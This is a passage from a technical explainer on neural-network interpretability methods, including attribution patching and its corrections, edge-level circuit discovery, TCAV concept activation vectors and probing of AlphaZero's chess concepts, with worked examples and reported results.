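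Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dt

Each term is the part of input feature i's attribution that flows through y. As the input moves along its line, y changes at the rate dy/dt = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂y/∂xᵢ, so the definition simplifies to

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dt) dt

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives this equivalence. With it, one can record y at each step and multiply the gradient there by the change in y since the last step, without computing how y depends on each pixel.

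Suppose a network computes y = 2x and then outputs min(y, 1), with input 1 and baseline 0. The output is saturated at the input, so its gradient with respect to y is 0. Conductance also includes the first half of the path from baseline to input, where the output rises with y from 0 to 1, so the conductance of y is 1.

The conductances of all units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). Each is a share of that total, as with integrated gradients, and does not predict the effect of patching a single unit. The difference shows in Dhamdhere and colleagues' own test on 100 photographs. They switched off filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image) one at a time in an Inception image classifier and compared each drop in the class score with several importance measures. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drops, while the gradient multiplied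 by the activation reached 0.92. Gradient times activation is the attribution patching estimate for setting a filter to zero, so it has an advantage in this test, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge.

Conductance did better than gradient times activation at finding filters that characterise a class. Classifiers trained on only the top five filters had an average accuracy of 69% when the filters were ranked by conductance and 57% when they were ranked by gradient times activation.

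### Edge attribution patching

A circuit consists of connections as well as components, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended attribution patching to edges. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

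(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input. Because that input is a sum, the gradient is the same for every edge that enters v. One backward pass therefore still covers the whole network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimates and keeps the top k.

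Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching of the same edges in a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they took as a sign that attribution patching exaggerates effects about twofold. However, the scatter alone could produce such a slope. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the exact effects' standard deviation to the estimates' standard deviation. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 implies that the two standard deviations were about equal.

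The worst outliers were edges from the embeddings. When Syed and colleagues gradually changed one of these edges from its clean value to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope greatly overestimated the effect of the full patch. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

Yet the same estimates were good at recovering circuits. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, Syed and colleagues varied k and measured how well the kept edges matched those in the known circuits. Averaged over the tasks, EAP did better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges exactly and discards those with little effect. ACDC did better on one task when it used KL divergence.

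The two results are compatible because choosing the top k edges requires only that the important ones rank above the rest. For example, four edges might have exact effects of 1, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01, and estimates of 0.3, 2, 0.05 and 0.01. The first two estimates are far off and in the wrong order, and R² is only 0.31, but keeping the two edges with the highest estimates still selects the right ones. The weak fit also comes from one small model, where a few outliers can dominate R², while the recovery result covers three tasks. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, so matching them doesn't prove that the ranking follows the true effects. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains, a combination that outperformed EAP alone on the documentation task.

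### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, object to judging circuits by overlap, because a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still fail to reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted. They call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the behaviour under that corruption, and they changed EAP to find more faithful circuits.

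Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over blends of the clean embeddings e and the corrupted embeddings e′:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1 to m

With m = 1, the method uses only the clean input and is the same as ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which in theory takes about five times as much compute. The blends also make KL divergence usable. In an unpatched clean run, the divergence from the clean output is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and ordinary EAP would score every edge at 0.

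On six tasks in GPT-2 small, including the name task, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits chosen by exact patching scores were more faithful than either on some tasks but not all, and Hanna and colleagues note that measuring each edge separately is an imperfect way to build a circuit.

The toy network suggests why. Noising h1 or h2 alone has no effect, so a circuit built from exact noising scores could leave out both and lose the entire output. EAP-IG moves all the inputs together, and with m = 5 it would give h1 and h2 each a score of size 0.4. These scores are wrong as estimates of the exact effects, but they keep both activations in the circuit. The faithfulness test also corrupts many edges at once, so a score from a joint path may suit it better than an accurate estimate of each edge's separate effect.

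### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a low estimate from attribution patching. They found two common causes and fixed both in a version called AtP\*.

The first is saturated attention. When one attention weight is close to 1, small changes to the query–key scores barely affect it. Suppose patching one key lowers its score from 6 to −6, and the weight is a sigmoid function of that score, as it is when only one key varies. The weight drops from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at the clean score is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

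AtP\* repairs this by calculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows:

1. Save the queries and keys from both runs, and the clean attention weights.
2. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys, or each corrupted key with the clean queries, and compute the attention weights that result.
3. Subtract the clean weights.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the attention weights.

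Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. In tests on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, the method gave much more accurate ranks to many queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked far too low.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the real effect. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A cancellation that depends on one layer disappears when that layer is blocked. The method requires no extra forward passes.

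Kramár and colleagues also take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that a component's positive and negative effects on different prompts don't cancel out. They found that attribution patching was better than every alternative they tested for finding the most important components quickly, and that AtP\* was better still. They use the estimates only to decide the order in which to measure components' effects exactly by patching.

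### A second-order correction

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, proposed correcting the estimate for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes along the patch. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of M, and the corrected estimate is

∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

If M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 3 to 0, the exact effect is −9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 6 × (−3) = −18. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order correction adds ½ × 2 × (−3)² = 9, which gives the exact effect of −9.

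H would be far too large to store, but the calculation needs only its product with δ, called the Hessian-vector product (HVP). This can be computed by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. A single correction can overshoot for large patches, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K steps and correct each one. For smooth functions, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as 1/K².

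The toy network's output is a straight line on either side of a kink, so the second derivative is zero at both ends of the patch and the corrected estimates are still 0 and 2. Dividing the patch into five steps gives an effect of size 0.8, but only because two of the five gradients fall on the sloping part. Current transformers mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, but a bend that is narrow compared with the patch causes much the same problem.

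Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the name task they swapped a name, and for factual prompts they replaced one token with a random one. They took the five heads with the largest exact effects and divided the average error by the range of exact effects. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients per head, 10 steps |
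|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Zhang and Wang also report reductions of 72% to 90% in the median error over all heads, most of which have small effects. For the heads that matter most, the reductions were large on the name task and modest on the facts task. The one-step version more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M.

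With more steps, integrated gradients along a head's own line should converge on the exact effect, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Curvature can't explain an error that persists like this. Part of it may come from a mismatch between the reference patch and the path that the researchers integrated along, which no correction for curvature would remove.

The correction did help find some overlooked heads. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has an exact effect of 0.765 on the name task, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, while the corrected estimate of 0.404 ranked it 12th.

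Zhang and Wang also compared the HVP with corrections that use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

### When to distrust an estimate

Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

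R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a) · δ|)

In the a² example, R is 9/18 = 0.5, which equals the error as a share of the estimate. For the layer-4 head, R was 1.32, a clear warning. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging those with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

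A low R does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate. In the toy network, the estimate at the corrupted end is twice the true effect, yet R is 0 because the second derivative is 0. At the clean end the estimate is 0, so R is undefined. Zhang and Wang's rule is to flag such cases.

The proposal is to compute R for every component and apply the HVP correction only where R is high. But R contains δᵀHδ, and the correction is half of that term, so applying it selectively saves no compute unless R is approximated by a method that needs less. R makes more sense for choosing which components to patch exactly.

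The main problem with the method as a whole is the amount of compute it needs. Zhang and Wang stress that per-head integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction on their larger models. Exact patching is a more relevant comparison. For a single head, it takes one forward pass and has no error, while the correction takes one forward and two backward passes.

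The HVP is therefore worth computing only if one calculation serves many components, which Zhang and Wang say is possible. However, multiplying H by all the patches at once gives component i the correction ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with every other component j, while the effect of patching i alone involves only the j = i term. When two of the same researchers later measured these interactions for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the name task, their combined size (the root of the summed squares) was 77 times the head's own curvature for the median head.

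### Learning from a few exact measurements

That measurement appears in Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, published in October. The method they propose there, Guided-AP, uses no second derivatives. It relies on the finding that on a single prompt, the errors of attribution patching tend to lean in the same direction. For the neurons of one layer, with a budget of 256 exact patches, it works like this:

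1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and calculate the error of each estimate.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Keep the exact values for all 256. Add the median of the 64 errors to every other estimate.

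The median describes the typical error better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, the median is 0.02, which is close to the error for four of them. The largest error raises the mean to 0.096, which isn't close to any of the five.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with a baseline that uses the same running time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. On Gemma-2-9B, with 100 prompts for each task, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower than the baseline's on the name task, 26% lower on facts and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, although only 10 prompts counted towards the Qwen3-32B result for names.

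The sample needs to be random because the errors of the largest estimates are not typical of the rest. When the researchers instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, nearly doubling it on the name task in Gemma.

They also timed several methods on 30 Gemma prompts per task. Error here is the sum of all absolute errors in a layer as a share of the sum of all absolute effects, and times are per layer:

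| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds | Agreement: error | Agreement: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 0.91% | 1.7 |
| HVP on 256 neurons, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.03% | 18.8 |
| HVP on 256 neurons, five steps | 1.31% | 169.2 | 0.93% | 169.7 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, 8 steps | 1.31% | 147.1 | 0.92% | 146.1 |
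| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 0.72% | 1.6 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 69.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with the five-step HVP took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. Across the three tasks, even the one-step version took 7 to 15 times as long as exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates, and it was slightly less accurate. This is strong evidence against using the HVP for individual neurons, at least with this implementation and hardware.

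Attribution patching alone was off by less than 2% on this measure, so Guided-AP's gains are small in absolute terms. Guided-AP and exact patches of the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP's correction mainly improves the many small estimates, which matter when a researcher adds up effects or compares whole layers. For a target error of at most 1%, Guided-AP was 7.9 times as fast as exact checks on the name task. On the agreement task, checking the 32 largest estimates was enough and took a third of the time. On the facts task, Guided-AP missed the target with an error of 1.2%.

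A second version uses exact measurements from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts for each task, calculated each head's average error, and used it to correct that head's average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, the correction cut the error of the averages by 75% in one model and 79% in another, with no exact patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They suspect a biased sample, because they had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was large. An average correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error.

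Where it did help, the researchers project that it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the effort it required. For analyses with fewer prompts, putting the same effort into exact patches works better.

### Screening, flagging and verifying

In practice, gradients are most useful for deciding what to patch:

1. **Screen.** Choose the prompts, the direction of patching and the output measure as for exact patching. KL divergence won't work with the gradient of the clean run. Estimate all the effects by attribution patching, recomputing the softmax for queries and keys. Average the absolute estimates over prompts, and keep the signed ones as well.
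2. **Flag.** Mark estimates that the gradient is likely to have got wrong. These include zero or tiny estimates for components whose activations differ greatly between the two runs, queries and keys whose attention weights are near 0 or 1, and edges from the embeddings. If the budget allows HVPs for some components, add those with a reliability score above about 0.3.
3. **Verify.** Patch the components with the largest estimates exactly, working downwards until the effects become too small to matter. Then patch the flagged ones.
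4. **Sample the rest.** Patch a random sample of 32 to 64 of the remaining components, spread over large and small estimates. If one turns out to have a large effect, the screening has missed something and the search should go wider. If the errors mostly share a sign, shift the unmeasured estimates by their median. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of the remaining components together, which lets them put a statistical limit on how large an effect they could have missed.
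5. **Test the set.** Corrupt everything outside the chosen components at once and check whether the behaviour survives.

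## Testing a concept with TCAV

TCAV multiplies a gradient by a direction learned from examples of a concept. Attribution patching uses the same kind of gradient but multiplies it by the difference between a component's activations in two runs.

### From examples to a score

To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, the procedure in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* goes as follows.

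1. Collect images that show the concept, here striped objects, and a set of random images. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Choose a layer, run the network on both sets and record the layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its decision boundary consists of the points a where w · a + b = 0, and the vector w is at right angles to it. Scale w to length 1 and point it towards the concept examples. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
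4. For each zebra image x, compute the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activation, and take its dot product with v. Call the result S(x).
5. Divide the number of images with S(x) > 0 by the total number of zebra images. This share is the TCAV score.

As a formula, step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activation for image x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into the zebra logit. S(x) is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves along v. Li explains that S(x) is positive whenever the angle between v and the gradient is less than 90 degrees.

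In the toy network, y = min(1, h1 + h2), suppose the CAV is (1, 0) and the class has ten inputs. For four of them, h1 + h2 is below 1, so the gradient is (1, 1) and S = 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. For the other six, h1 + h2 is above 1, so the output is saturated, the gradient is (0, 0) and S = 0. The TCAV score is 4/10 = 0.4.

The score of 0.4 is below 0.5 only because zeros count as not positive. No input has a negative sensitivity, and moving along the CAV never lowers y. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the usual reading of such scores. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes inputs towards the class, a low score means that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. On that reading, 0.4 would wrongly suggest that the concept slightly opposes the class.

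The zeros also come from saturation, so they don't prove that h1 has no effect on those six inputs.

### Frequency and size

The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which the sensitivity S is positive, so it ignores how large a concept's effect is. Suppose S is 0.01 for all ten inputs of a class. The score is then 1, the highest possible. A second concept, with an S of 5 for six inputs and −0.1 for the other four, scores only 0.6, although its average sensitivity is 2.96, almost 300 times that of the first. Kim and colleagues chose this share because it is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they note that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead.

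Captum, a software library from Facebook, reports both. Its tutorial, *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset*, tests the striped concept on 50 zebra images and three layers of the image classifier GoogleNet. It trains one set of CAVs against each of two random sets:

| Layer | Share, random set A | Magnitude, random set A | Share, random set B | Magnitude, random set B |
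|---|---|---|---|---|
| inception4c | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| inception4d | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| inception4e | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

At inception4d, changing only the random images halves the magnitude and leaves the share at 1. The share is more stable here, but 1 is its maximum, so it could not rise if the concept mattered twice as much.

The tutorial's figures come from a variant of TCAV that uses the average gradient along the integrated gradients path instead of the gradient at the image itself. On the toy network with baseline (0, 0), every path begins where the output still rises with h1, so all ten inputs would have a positive average and the score would be 1 instead of 0.4. Two published TCAV scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same kind of gradient.

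Another way to measure the size of an effect is to move the activation a finite distance along the CAV and run the rest of the network. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) does this and records how the prediction changes. A long step, like any patch, may take the activation out of distribution. The derivative avoids this risk because it involves only tiny steps.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the concept makes the class more probable, because the derivative measures the change in only one logit. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit by 1 and the tiger logit by 2, it makes "zebra" less probable relative to "tiger". The gradient of the difference between the two logits would show this.

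### Repeated runs and the significance test

Any two sets of images will produce a direction, even if both sets are random, and that direction can get a high score. In the toy network, a random direction (v1, v2) has S = v1 + v2 on the four unsaturated inputs and 0 on the rest. Its score is 0.4 when v1 + v2 is positive, which is half the time, and 0 otherwise. A single score of 0.4 therefore does not distinguish the concept from a random direction. The problem is worst at a layer that feeds directly into the logits, because the gradient of a logit there is the same for every input, so every CAV scores 0 or 1.

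Kim and colleagues keep the concept examples fixed, draw a new set of random examples, train a new CAV and repeat, typically 500 times. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores each time. They apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and keep the concept only if the average differs significantly from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

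Li describes a different test, which compares the concept's scores from at least ten random sets with scores from random CAVs, each trained to separate one random set from another. The two tests can disagree. In the toy network, random directions average 0.2 because six inputs can never count as positive. A concept that consistently scores 0.4 is therefore significantly below 0.5 but well above the random average. The comparison with random CAVs gives the more sensible answer here because saturated inputs affect both sets of scores in the same way.

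The random scores have to come from separate classifiers. The Captum tutorial instead compares the striped scores with the scores for the random side of the same classifiers. A classifier that separates two groups has only one boundary, so the second score is 1 minus the first, as with 0.98 and 0.02 in the tutorial's output. The test is therefore equivalent to comparing the striped scores with 0.5 and counting each of the four runs twice, which makes the t statistic about 1.4 times too large.

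The test catches spurious results. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer of GoogleNet but failed the test. Li reports an example with 50 images per set and ten random sets, in which "striped" and "zigzagged" passed for the zebra class and "dotted" again failed.

A concept can pass the significance test without being important. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045, and the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Every run also uses the same concept examples, so a flaw in those examples will produce consistent scores. For example, if all the striped pictures are close-ups, all 500 CAVs may partly encode "close-up".

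### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tested concepts from colours to gender and race in two widely used image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense: red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to rank arms above the other concepts. This fits earlier work in which images generated to show what a network had learned about dumbbells included an arm holding one. The classifiers were also sensitive to concepts they had not been explicitly trained to recognise, such as "female" for the class "apron".

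These results are encouraging, but a method that merely reproduced people's associations would also produce them. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. For each network, they replaced a different share of the captions with random words, so some networks could rely on the captions and others could not. They then tested each network on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had been using the picture.

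By this standard, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, the networks used the picture more as the captions became less reliable, and the score for the picture concept also rose. Kim and colleagues chart this match for these two classes, a total of eight comparisons.

The standard is approximate because removing the captions is a noising test, which would not detect a network's use of the caption if the picture alone was enough to classify the image.

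Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge two of these networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction. One network had trained only with correct captions and the other only with random ones. Half the maps came from integrated gradients and half from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. In each of six tasks, a participant saw four images with their maps and rated, on a ten-point scale, how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

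Participants judged the order of importance correctly from the maps 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept.

This is good evidence that people cannot reliably answer such a question by looking at a handful of maps. It is weaker evidence that TCAV is more accurate than integrated gradients, because the participants never saw TCAV scores and the experiment compared their impressions with a calculated number. Adding up the integrated gradients attributions of the caption's pixels would also give a number, but the experiment didn't test this.

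The last case was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can destroy sight, from photographs of the retina. Its scale runs from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use at that level and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, a type of aneurysm had a relatively high score, although it is a sign of a more severe grade. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted the network to give this sign less weight at level 1.

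The finding gave the doctor something specific to investigate, but it doesn't explain the errors by itself. A positive sensitivity means that moving activations along the aneurysm direction raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would favour the correct grade. The direction could account for the errors only if it raised the level 2 logit by more, and Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison.

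### Choosing the layer, the examples and the classifier

The accuracy of the classifier from step 3 is a first check on the layer. If the classifier cannot separate held-out concept examples from random images, its normal vector does not represent the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, rose in the higher layers. Li warns that a very shallow network may have no layer that separates a concept well enough.

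High classifier accuracy only makes a layer eligible for testing, because a concept can be easy to decode from a layer where the network doesn't use it. The TCAV score can also depend on the layer. In one of the comparisons in *GCAV* (2025), TCAV scores averaged 0.81 across layers with a standard deviation of 0.14. Reporting scores for several layers is therefore better than picking the layer with the highest score.

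How the concept examples differ from the random set matters more than how many there are. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30, Li recommends more than 50, and the Captum tutorial uses 120. Abstract concepts such as happiness need more. In the tutorial, the striped pictures come from a collection of textures and the random ones from ImageNet, which contains ordinary photographs, so the CAV may partly separate textures from photographs.

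A relative CAV avoids this by contrasting related concepts, for example striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. Features that all the textures share then no longer help the classifier separate them. This also changes what the score means. A high relative score means that stripes support the class more than dots or meshes do, though all three could support it or all three could oppose it.

Sorting new images by how closely their activations align with the CAV can show what the CAV represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example images wore suits and ties.

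Researchers commonly use logistic regression or a linear support vector machine as the classifier. The latter finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. A simpler method, the difference of means, needs no training and subtracts the average activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of 46.4 times for this method. The speed is useful for projects such as *FastCAV* (2025), which tracks concepts across a network's layers and during its training, and needs a new CAV at every point.

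The difference of means and the classifier's vector can point in different directions. Suppose a layer has two activations, a = c + n and b = n, where c is 1 for striped images and 0 for others, and n is the image's brightness. If the striped images and the others are equally bright on average, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the change that adding stripes makes to the activation. A classifier does better by computing a − b, because the brightness cancels out and leaves c, so its direction is (1, −1). If the class logit is a + 2b, the gradient is (1, 2). Stripes raise this logit, and the difference of means gives a TCAV score of 1. Along the classifier's direction, however, the derivative is negative (1 − 2 = −1 before scaling), so the score is 0.

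*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes this criticism of classifier-based CAVs in general. A classifier's weights are trained to separate the two sets, so they also respond to signals unrelated to the concept. The paper proposes CAVs that follow only the concept's signal. Difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes every average difference between the two sets. If the striped images in the example were also brighter by 1, the difference of means would be (2, 1), a mixture of stripes and brightness, while the classifier's direction would stay the same. Researchers can compute both vectors and treat a conflict between their scores as a warning.

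### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A researcher can also stop after training the classifier, without computing any derivatives. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had still learned concepts that human players use.

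They defined each concept as a function of the position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates things like king safety and threats separately. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activations at each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points during the network's training. They penalized the probes' weights to keep the probes sparse, because each block has 16,384 activations. The training sets had up to 100,000 positions, and the researchers scored the probes on new ones.

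They also trained probes on the raw input, on a network with random weights and on random labels, to rule out concepts that a probe could read directly off the board. Many concepts were far easier to predict in the trained network than in these controls. From 64,000 training steps onwards, for example, a probe at block 10 accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly.

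The probe's largest errors showed that it had learned a quantity close but not identical to Stockfish's score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for the recapture.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, here and in a longer 2021 version, that these probing results don't show what the network uses. They also fitted a separate model that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from the concepts. After 128,000 steps, this model's relative piece values approached those in chess textbooks. But the model took the concept values from the board, not from the network's activations, so it doesn't show that the network evaluates positions using the information the probes found.

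A sensitivity test would connect the two. One could take the direction for "can capture the opponent's queen" at block 10, compute the derivative of AlphaZero's evaluation along it for many positions, and compare the share of positive derivatives with the share for random directions. Stockfish's imbalance concept, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, would also be worth testing. Probes could read it from early blocks but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in the model of the evaluation. Either the network uses imbalance for intermediate steps and then discards it, or it never uses it. A derivative taken at an early block could help to show which is true.

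Even a clear result would not show whether the direction represented the concept or something that accompanies it. Changing only the concept would help distinguish these, but the rules of chess often prevent it. If a queen is pinned against its king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids this constraint but may push the network out of distribution. The sparse probes are also not ideal for this, because the penalty may have left out many activations that carry the same information.

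A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's activations for vectors representing concepts absent from human games. It kept the concepts that another AI agent could learn from example positions, and four of the world's top grandmasters then studied the positions. This tests whether a concept is teachable and useful, but not how strongly AlphaZero's own evaluation depends on it.

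## When concept vectors give the wrong answer

Two researchers can test the same concept on the same network and get different TCAV scores because they drew different random images. One might get 0.7 and conclude that the concept supports the class, while the other gets 0.5 and sees no consistent effect. Repeating the test with new random images reveals this error. A CAV that represents the wrong thing is harder to notice, because it can give the same misleading score every time.

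### Scores that change between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much a CAV varies with the choice of random examples when the concept examples stay fixed. Under mild assumptions, they proved that the total variance of the CAV's components falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image–text models roughly matched this. The variance of the sensitivity S(x), the derivative of the class logit along the CAV for an input x, falls at the same rate.

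In most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as N grew, which they attribute largely to inputs with a sensitivity close to zero. Suppose a concept has no effect on the zebra logit for a certain image. The measured sensitivity might be 0.3 in one run and −0.2 in the next with few random examples, or 0.003 and −0.002 with far more. The extra examples make the measurement much more precise, but the image still counts as 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. All the images in a run share one CAV, so many of them can switch together.

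Averaging the scores of s separately trained CAVs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random examples among several runs to get a stable score. To get a stable direction, for instance to steer a network by adding the CAV to its activations, they recommend using all the examples to compute one CAV as a difference of means.

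*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) argues against splitting the examples. Each CAV then gets fewer examples and is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an input has a true sensitivity μ, and a CAV trained on all the examples measures it with standard error τ. That CAV gives a positive sign with probability Φ(μ/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the examples are split into s batches, the probability for each CAV is Φ(μ/(τ√s)). If μ is twice τ, the input's average score is 0.98 with one CAV and 0.84 with four batches.

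Their alternative trains a single CAV on all the examples and replaces the count of positive signs with a gradual one:

score = (1/m) Σ Φ(κ · S(xᵢ)/τᵢ), summed over the m inputs of the class

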